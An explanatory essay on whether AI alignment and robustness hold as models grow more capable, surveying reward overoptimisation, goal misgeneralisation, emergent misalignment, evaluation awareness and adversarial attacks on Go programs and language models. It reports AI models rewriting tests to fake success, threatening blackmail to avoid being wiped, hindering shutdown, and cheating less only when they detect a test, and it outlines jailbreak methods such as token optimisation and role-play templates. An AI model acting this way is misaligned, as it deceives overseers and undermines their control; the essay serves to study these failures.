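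A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every such case. They also found cases in which a flawed reward did no harm. In one version of the video game, the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points. Greater capability does harm when the best strategy for the flawed reward is bad for the true objective, and a developer may not know this until an agent finds that strategy.

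### How demanding the requirement should be

One commenter on the 2018 post was less concerned about scaling down and relative capability than about growth, because developers can often measure the first two. If tests show that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail, there is little reason to worry about its weakness. The commenter's own scheme probably needed only the assumption that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. Another commenter replied that this assumption may not be enough when the parts do different jobs. Even if one model does both jobs, its ability to write misleading plans could improve faster over a series of updates than its ability to detect them. The first commenter agreed that these are the interesting cases.

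adamShimi, in a comment on Garrabrant's post, also doubted that relative capability was as fundamental as the other two forms, since there is no general reason to expect parts to differ greatly when developers train them in the same way. That covers fewer cases than it may seem to. A company that buys its code-writing model from one developer and its reviewer from another has no such assurance. It can measure the reviewer's catch rate on the new model's code, but it has to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

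*Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, defends the form that the first commenter considered less important. It applies the idea to arguments that solving one problem completely would solve another. For example, some researchers have argued that alignment reduces to interpretability, the study of what a model is computing internally, because people who could see everything a model was going to do could catch every problem in advance. This argument requires complete or nearly complete interpretability. If interpretability were very good but missed some relevant part of the model, it would still be useful, but other work on alignment might still be necessary.

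Conjecture acknowledges that this changes the question, because the imperfect part is now the safety method and not necessarily the AI. The essay and the commenter can both be right. Measurement removes the worry about scaling down when developers know how good a component has to be. But nobody knows how good an interpretability method has to be, so a high score on today's tests can't show that it is good enough.

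Robustness to growth in capability is also a matter of degree. Another commenter pointed out that properties of complex systems that look independent of scale usually hold only over some orders of magnitude. The formulas for overoptimisation are an example. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula up to 60,000 answers, and they think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite. Anyone who claims that a safety method survives growth in capability should therefore state the range over which it has been tested. For the same reason, failing the maximisation test need not rule out a design. One reader of the post worried that people would discard promising ideas that didn't scale but that others might have repaired.

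### Whether growth in capability is another distribution shift

A more capable system takes on longer tasks, reaches situations that weaker systems never did, and gives its overseers outputs unlike those they learned from. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls operating at a highly intelligent level "a drastic shift in distribution" from operating at a lower one. The decline in true reward fits this description, since the reward model fails on answers outside its training distribution.

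A common remedy for distribution shift also helps here. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the new outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run of reinforcement learning into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true reward by

b × d × log k

where d is the total distance travelled. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, so each further stage adds less. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, and it can't hold for very large k.

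But in the traffic simulation, the road and the other drivers were the same for small and large networks. The change came from the larger network's choice of strategy. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article on a website for technical explanations, describes this mathematically. Let U be the objective that the system optimises and V what people value, with V = 0 for never running the system at all. A weak system chooses from a small set of strategies Π₁, and a stronger one from a larger set Π₂. In simplified form, the problem occurs when

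V(the strategy in Π₁ with the highest U) > 0

V(the strategy in Π₂ with the highest U) < 0

Suppose a system's objective is to make people smile. A weak system can do this only by performing its tasks well, but a stronger one could give people heroin. The objective and the way the system chooses strategies haven't changed, but the strategy that best achieves the objective is now harmful. Reweighting the training data can't correct this, since the data contain no example of the new strategy. A developer would have to think of the strategy in advance or build the system so that it doesn't use unfamiliar strategies.

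A capable system may also change its behavior because it is being tested. If its objective differs from what its programmers intended, and it can predict that they would change the objective if they noticed, it serves that objective best by behaving well until they can no longer intervene. Arbital compares testing a weak AI to drawing samples from a barrel. The samples support statistical guarantees about further draws from the same barrel but not about draws from a different one, though they can still be informative if the two barrels are similar. Researchers disagree about how similar weak and strong systems are. If a system adapts to the test, even samples from the right barrel stop being informative. For example, if a well-intentioned system and a deceptive one would each pass 99% of the time, a pass does not change the odds that the system is deceptive.

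Even without deception, a reward model faces something closer to malicious input than to ordinary distribution shift. When the reward model improves, its inputs change because training pushes the policy towards whatever errors remain, even if nobody intends this.

To find out which problem it has, the company could retrain its reviewer on faults from the new code-writing model, then train that model against the improved reviewer. If the reviewer's catch rate recovers and stays high, unfamiliar code was probably the cause. If it recovers and then falls again, the code-writing model is finding new weaknesses in the reviewer, and the company needs to limit how far it optimises the model against the reviewer as well as collect more examples.

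## Failures of competence and failures of aim

Suppose the company moves its code-writing model to an unfamiliar software project and asks for a new payment feature. In one trial, the model writes code that won't run. In another, it rewrites the project's automated tests to accept anything and reports that the work is finished. Neither trial produces the feature, so both score zero on a benchmark that counts working features.

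The code that won't run is a failure of competence, because the model is no longer effective in the new conditions. A model that rewrites the tests is still effective, but it pursues something nobody intended, which is a failure of aim. More practice on similar projects would probably help with the broken code, but it could make the model better at getting around the tests.

### Two axes instead of one scale

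*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes treating robustness as two quantities, one for how well a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions and one for how well its alignment does. The note came out of work on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves plan towards an objective. Training selects such a model for its good behaviour, but several objectives can produce the same behaviour during training. If the model has learned an unintended objective, its behaviour reveals this only when conditions change.

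| | Intended aim carries over | Intended aim does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence carries over** | The model builds the feature | The model skilfully rewrites the tests |
| **Competence does not carry over** | The model tries to build the feature and fails | The model tries to rewrite the tests and fails |

Mikulik links the two ways of failing to a distinction that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew between benign and malign failures. A failure is benign if the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it can't handle, and malign if the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. A benign failure can still cause a disaster if the system is in charge of something dangerous. But Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to rule out every benign failure. He saw some hope of ruling out malign failures, even in the worst case,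 through adversarial training, verification and inspection of a model's internal workings.

The two vocabularies differ in how they classify failures caused by attackers. An agent that obeys instructions planted in a web page may carry them out competently, so this is a failure of aim by the definition used here. Christiano counted failures that serve an outside attacker as benign, because they don't consistently favour the AI's own goals over people's.

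He also acknowledged that failures of competence and failures of aim can be hard to distinguish when a system searches for the strategy that best satisfies its prediction of what a person wants. A slight error in the prediction looks like a lack of competence, but a strong search exploits it, much as strong optimisation exploits the errors of a reward model.

### When better generalisation makes a system more dangerous

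On a single scale, more robustness is always better. With two axes it may not be. Let c be the chance that a system acts effectively in new conditions, and a the chance that it pursues the intended aim when it does. Count an intended success as a gain of 1, an effective action towards an unintended aim as a loss of L, and an ineffective action as 0. The expected result of a task is then

c × [a − (1 − a)L]

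Greater competence helps only if a, the probability that the system pursues the intended aim, is larger than L/(1 + L), where L is the harm from a failure of aim divided by the benefit of a success. If a failure of aim does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the system has to pursue the intended aim more than 90% of the time for added competence to help.

Suppose a is 80% and a new model raises c from 50% to 90%. The share of tasks done as intended rises from 40% to 72%, which would appear as a large improvement on a benchmark. But the share of effective, unintended actions also rises, from 10% to 18%, and the expected result falls from −0.5 to −0.9, so the company would be better off with the less competent model.

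Mikulik reaches the same conclusion in words and gives the example of a system capable enough to hinder attempts to shut it down. A system that stopped acting competently in that unfamiliar situation would be easy to switch off. One commenter on *2-D Robustness* added that failures of competence may disappear as models grow, while failures of alignment may get worse.

A related argument concerns objectives that are wrong from the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples of systems exploiting a flawed objective did little harm, and that developers could usually correct the objective afterwards. They argue that pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes nevertheless tends towards catastrophe once a system is capable enough. This conclusion may not apply while a developer can still revise the objective,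 but if the system can prevent the revision, the objective is fixed and the argument applies.

### Goal misgeneralisation in small systems

A system can also acquire the wrong aim from a correct objective. Researchers first demonstrated such goal misgeneralisation in simple games.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

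Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. The change is small, but it requires someone to notice beforehand that the coin is always at the end of the level.

In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good policy. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

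Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) described further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner, and when the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following even though it was losing reward. The researchers also gave the language model Gopher example dialogues about sums with exactly two unknown values, in which the model asked for both values and then answered. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher asked a needless question before answering.

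These systems were weak and their mistakes were harmless. The experiments establish that ordinary distribution shift can leave a system competent but pursuing the wrong aim, even with no attacker and no error in the reward, but they don't show how often this happens in larger models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A narrow change in a language model's training can alter its aim on unrelated inputs. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without disclosing the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

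In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model wrote the same kind of code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the faulty code alone can't have caused the misalignment. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would hide faults from a user, and this affected its answers on other subjects.

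The company's usual tests would probably miss such a change. A code benchmark would show more security faults, but the company could mistake these for a loss of competence. The benchmark would also have no questions about what AI should do to people.

### Which alignment training carries over

If the effects of harmful training can spread beyond its subject, those of beneficial training might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email assistant learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

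Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
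| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example behind the 15% figure, the assistant declined to misbehave in a situation much like the test. Training on that behaviour alone helped little, but training on examples that also gave good reasons for it helped much more. The advice examples were less like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, without tools or any threat to itself. They still matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

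Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. A model produced the advice by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

On a separate automated audit covering a wider range of bad behaviour, however, training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misalignment, while the advice-trained model had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Direct training therefore left the developers worse informed, because it removed the warning sign from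 their test but left most of the problem in place.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, although other training had taught the model to act through tools. They suggest that in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety exercises helped.

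On this account, the model's competence generalized further than its aim simply because developers had trained competence more broadly. This explanation is encouraging because developers can broaden alignment training too. But the experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested more directly how stories and other writing about AI influence models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Only some questions had matching documents in the training data.

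| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the positive documents carried over to questions they had not covered, but the harm from the negative ones did not. The ordinary model and the model trained on positive documents then received the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on positive documents. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. All the questions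 also had the same format, so even those the documents had not covered were not very far from the training data.

Documents seen earlier in training can also determine what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they first trained on documents describing different intended values. As in CoinRun, the examples of good behaviour fit more than one aim, but here the earlier documents, rather than chance, determined which one the model learned.

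Other evidence supports some optimism about known problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten faults had already been described well enough for public benchmarks to measure them.

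Experience with current models seems less favourable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for Anthropic in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement about a whole programme of work and gives no measured rate, but it was written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, at the same company. A few training methods can carry over well even if many don't, and a developer can't yet tell which will without testing each one on situations unlike its training data.

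### Predicting what training will change

It would help to know before training which other behaviours a change will affect. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. They then tested each trained model on dilemmas in which two values supported different actions, 11,188 in all.

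Write a for how far the model acts on some other value before the training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ for how far it does so afterwards. The effect on that value is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

(a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

If training for honesty raises a model's score on fairness from 0.6 to 0.7, it closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the effect is 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45, the effect is −0.25.

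Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from how similar two values are. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted them (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied each value predicted them better (0.45). The highest possible correlation for this type of measure was about 0.89.

People who design a constitution mostly discuss it in words, and the 0.05 suggests that the wording is a poor guide to which values will change together. A correlation of 0.45 is high enough to help choose which side effects to test for, but too low to replace the tests. Real alignment training also combines many values at once, which may produce effects that training on one value doesn't.

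### When a model recognises the test

These measurements all assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Every test differs from real use in some way, but an ordinary distribution shift affects a model whether or not it can detect the shift. A model that detects tests can behave one way in them and another way elsewhere.

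An increase in competence can hide a failure of aim. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see it cheat on 2% of tests. If its successor recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will see it cheat on 0.5%. The successor appears to cheat a quarter as often, although both models cheat equally often in real use.

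The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic has since published measurements for its own models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

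The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, relays these figures and objects that the company's wording leaves it unclear how common the awareness is. More importantly, the figures don't show how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. A model that believes a situation is staged might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Developers want evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whatever it believes about being tested, and Anthropic asks Claude for this in its constitution.

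In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Two Claude models received a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
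| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. Across a wider set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and it also gamed a programming task that nobody had designed as a temptation. One would expect this pattern if Fable 5.2's good record came partly from recognising obvious tests.

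The evidence is thin, and peralice calls it very tentative. The table covers one environment, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference. The added line may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted, in which case Fable 5.2 was following instructions better rather than hiding anything. A version with an equally strong hint about honest work but no mention of a benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

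Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes tools that inspect activations directly.

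### Whether ability and aim can be separated

The two-axis picture assumes that a system's behaviour divides into an ability and an aim. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine the division. Write π for everything a system does, R for its goal, expressed as a reward, and p for the planner that turns the goal into behaviour:

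π = p(R)

Many pairs of a planner p and a reward R give the same policy π. The CoinRun agent might be competent and have the goal of reaching the end of the level. Its goal might instead be the coin, and it might be bad at finding coins in unusual places. Or its goal might be the exact opposite of what it achieves, and it might always choose the worst action for that goal. Watching it play more levels would not show which pair is right, because each can account for everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since some absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible ones.

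One such dispute, in the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, concerned an image classifier that an attacker had fooled into misidentifying a panda. One person called this a pure failure of capability. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of aim, if the aim was to classify pandas correctly. A third considered it neither, because the classifier had done well on its training objective, which did not reward withstanding attacks.

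The third commenter suggested a clearer case. Some robots plan by searching for movements that score well on a reward function R written by a programmer. In a new environment, the search may be too hard, so the robot scores poorly on R. We can call this a failure of competence because we know what R is.

For trained models R is unknown, but the same commenter replied that people have more evidence than observed behaviour. They can often find out which axis has failed by changing the prompt or training the model a little more. If the code-writing model builds the payment feature as soon as someone tells it not to touch the tests, it already had the ability. If it still can't build the feature after several hundred worked examples, the problem is more likely to be a lack of ability.

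The experiments on Claude fit this reasoning. Training Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of ethical advice almost eliminated its misbehaviour without teaching it anything about reading emails or using tools, so a lack of skill can't have been the cause. Similarly, one added line can't have given Fable 5.2 the ability to complete the task honestly, although it did give the model information about its situation.

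William_S, another commenter, proposed measuring competence by inferring from a system's behaviour in new conditions what reward it appears to pursue, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs to do equally well. More steps would indicate that more competence had carried over. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine the reward, so the result depends on the assumptions behind the inference. Mikulik conceded in the original note that neither axis had an obvious measure.

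The practical tests can mislead too. A few hundred examples may teach a skill the model lacked, which would make a failure of competence look like one of aim. The company can check for this by giving the same examples to a model it knows is weaker. If the weaker model improves just as quickly, the examples are probably teaching the skill.

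## Whether more capable models resist attack better

More capable models sometimes resist attack better, but not always. A code reviewer that understood programs as well as the best programmers would see through a disguise that fools a weaker reviewer. If attacks succeed only because today's systems aren't capable enough, general progress might make special defences unnecessary. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, safety researchers have often assumed that this will happen. The essay notes that pretraining makes image classifiers harder to attack and that some weaknesses look like plain incompetence. But it also describes a program that was far better than any person at its task and still lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

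### A superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its strength depends on the amount of search per move, measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

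Go should favour the defender, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the Go program KataGo trained entirely against opponents that were trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

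Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo searched with 10 million visits per move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

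Amateurs can beat the adversary, so Wang and colleagues hadn't simply found a more efficient way to train a stronger Go player. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring attack. The retrained network never lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against it and tested two further defenses.

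| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
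| New program with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training the adversary that uses this attack took 6% as much computation as training the KataGo network it beat.

The nine rounds were a form of adversarial training. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the adversary to beat the improved version. The final KataGo reliably beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo.

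For the last repair, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo's original network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and its developer had suggested that this caused it to misjudge large rings. They therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at about the level of top professionals but had the same weakness.

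The repairs made attacks harder. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%, compared with 97% for the original attack. But the retrained networks learned to handle only the rings they had encountered, whereas people see the various rings as one idea and can easily teach a novice to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely explore such positions. If so, the results are strong evidence that superhuman average play doesn't guarantee good worst-case play, but weaker evidence about systems trained in other ways.

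### Larger language models

Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they might not share KataGo's weakness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. They trained models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), to classify texts, for instance as spam or not. Their main attack added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text, then used the model's internal calculations to find replacements for them that made an error more likely.

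Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size seemed to make no difference.

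Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round required more. They also resisted the attack better than smaller models when the attack text appeared near the end of the input instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted it when the text appeared at the beginning.

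Howe and colleagues then compared spending by the two sides. Let D be the computation that the developer spends on adversarial training, and A the computation that an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the results roughly fit

A = k × D^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. In the long run, an attacker can therefore keep up while spending less and less relative to the developer. But on the spam task, larger models required more computation to attack for the same spending on defence. If that continued, very large models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from models that are small by current standards, and it assumes that attackers don't invent better methods.

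The type of attack matters as much as the size of the model. *Risk Under Pressure* compares three ways of getting Qwen2.5 models to answer harmful requests. The first uses the model's internal calculations to find tokens to add to the request, as in the experiments on classifiers. The second has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third uses ready-made templates such as role-play. The paper measures computation in trillions of arithmetic operations.

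| Attack | Computation for 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Computation for 50% success, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten steps, 0.5 billion | Success within ten steps, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised tokens | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The first attack took 20 times as much compute on the larger model, but an attacker could use templates instead and still succeed 94% of the time. Attackers can also avoid some of that compute by optimising the tokens on a small model and copying them to a larger one. Tokens found on the model with 0.5 billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a newer model with 8 billion.

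Developers also make models more capable through further training, which can weaken their resistance. Tulu 3, a family of openly available models, includes versions saved after successive stages of training. Within ten steps, templates broke the version trained on example answers 50% of the time. The rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that the last stage may have made careful refusals less of a priority.

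Larger reward models were not consistently harder to fool either. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 26 million comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. In one attack, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and checked whether its score went up, which happened more often with larger models.

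### A case where capacity helped

Language models can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. An attacker may corrupt those examples. In *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Liu proved a limit on the resulting error for a simplified model with a single layer:

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N

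Here ρ is how far the attacker can shift the tasks, d is the number of values that define a task, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The capacity m is the width of the model's attention heads, the components that relate parts of the input to each other. C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. Quadrupling m halves the second term, so the model can tolerate roughly twice the shift as long as that term dominates. The third term doesn't depend on m, so extra capacity eventually stops helping unless the prompt also contains more examples.

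Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model stayed more than 70% accurate. With eight examples, this share rose from 44% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 51% with 1.5 billion and 59% with 3 billion. With four examples, it was slightly higher for the model with 3 billion parameters (60%) than for the one with 7 billion (57%). Zhang and colleagues describe corrupting at most half of the labels, so the figures above 50% are presumably extrapolations.

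Models that couldn't learn the task from correct examples scored close to zero. This is partly due to how robustness was measured, because a model that is less than 70% accurate before an attack can't stay above 70% during one. So some of the apparent gain in robustness is a gain in ordinary accuracy.

### Giving a model time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can make them more capable by letting them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning also protects OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attack. In one experiment, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make them answer "42". For a given strength of attack, the attacker's success rate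 usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training. Longer reasoning also protected a model against instructions planted in web pages it read.

Thinking for longer helped much less with requests for harmful information. The attacker could rephrase a request until it was no longer clear that the rules forbade an answer, and more thinking doesn't settle what the rules should be. Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The average number of attempts needed for a successful attack rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, but was about 16 at all three levels in between. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks. Attackers can also try to make a model think less. One such prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, though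 a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

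The result reversed when they assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning and checked whether it contained the forbidden content. For one model, the share of cases without such content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Small risks add up over a long text, as they do over an attacker's repeated tries. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the total chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal, since a password is lost as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem, because a model that uses tools while it reasons could carry out a planted instruction before it gives its answer.

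McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, asked why reasoning had helped so little against altered images. They suggested that a model can apply a protective instruction only if it still understands the attacked input, which requires the model to already be somewhat robust. To test this, they compared three similar models that had different amounts of adversarial training. An attacker altered images to make the models misidentify a property such as an object's shape. The protective instruction told each model to trust a written description of the object, and the prompt repeated that description up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed.

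| Adversarial training | Smaller changes, no instruction | Smaller changes, description repeated five times | Larger changes, no instruction | Larger changes, description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
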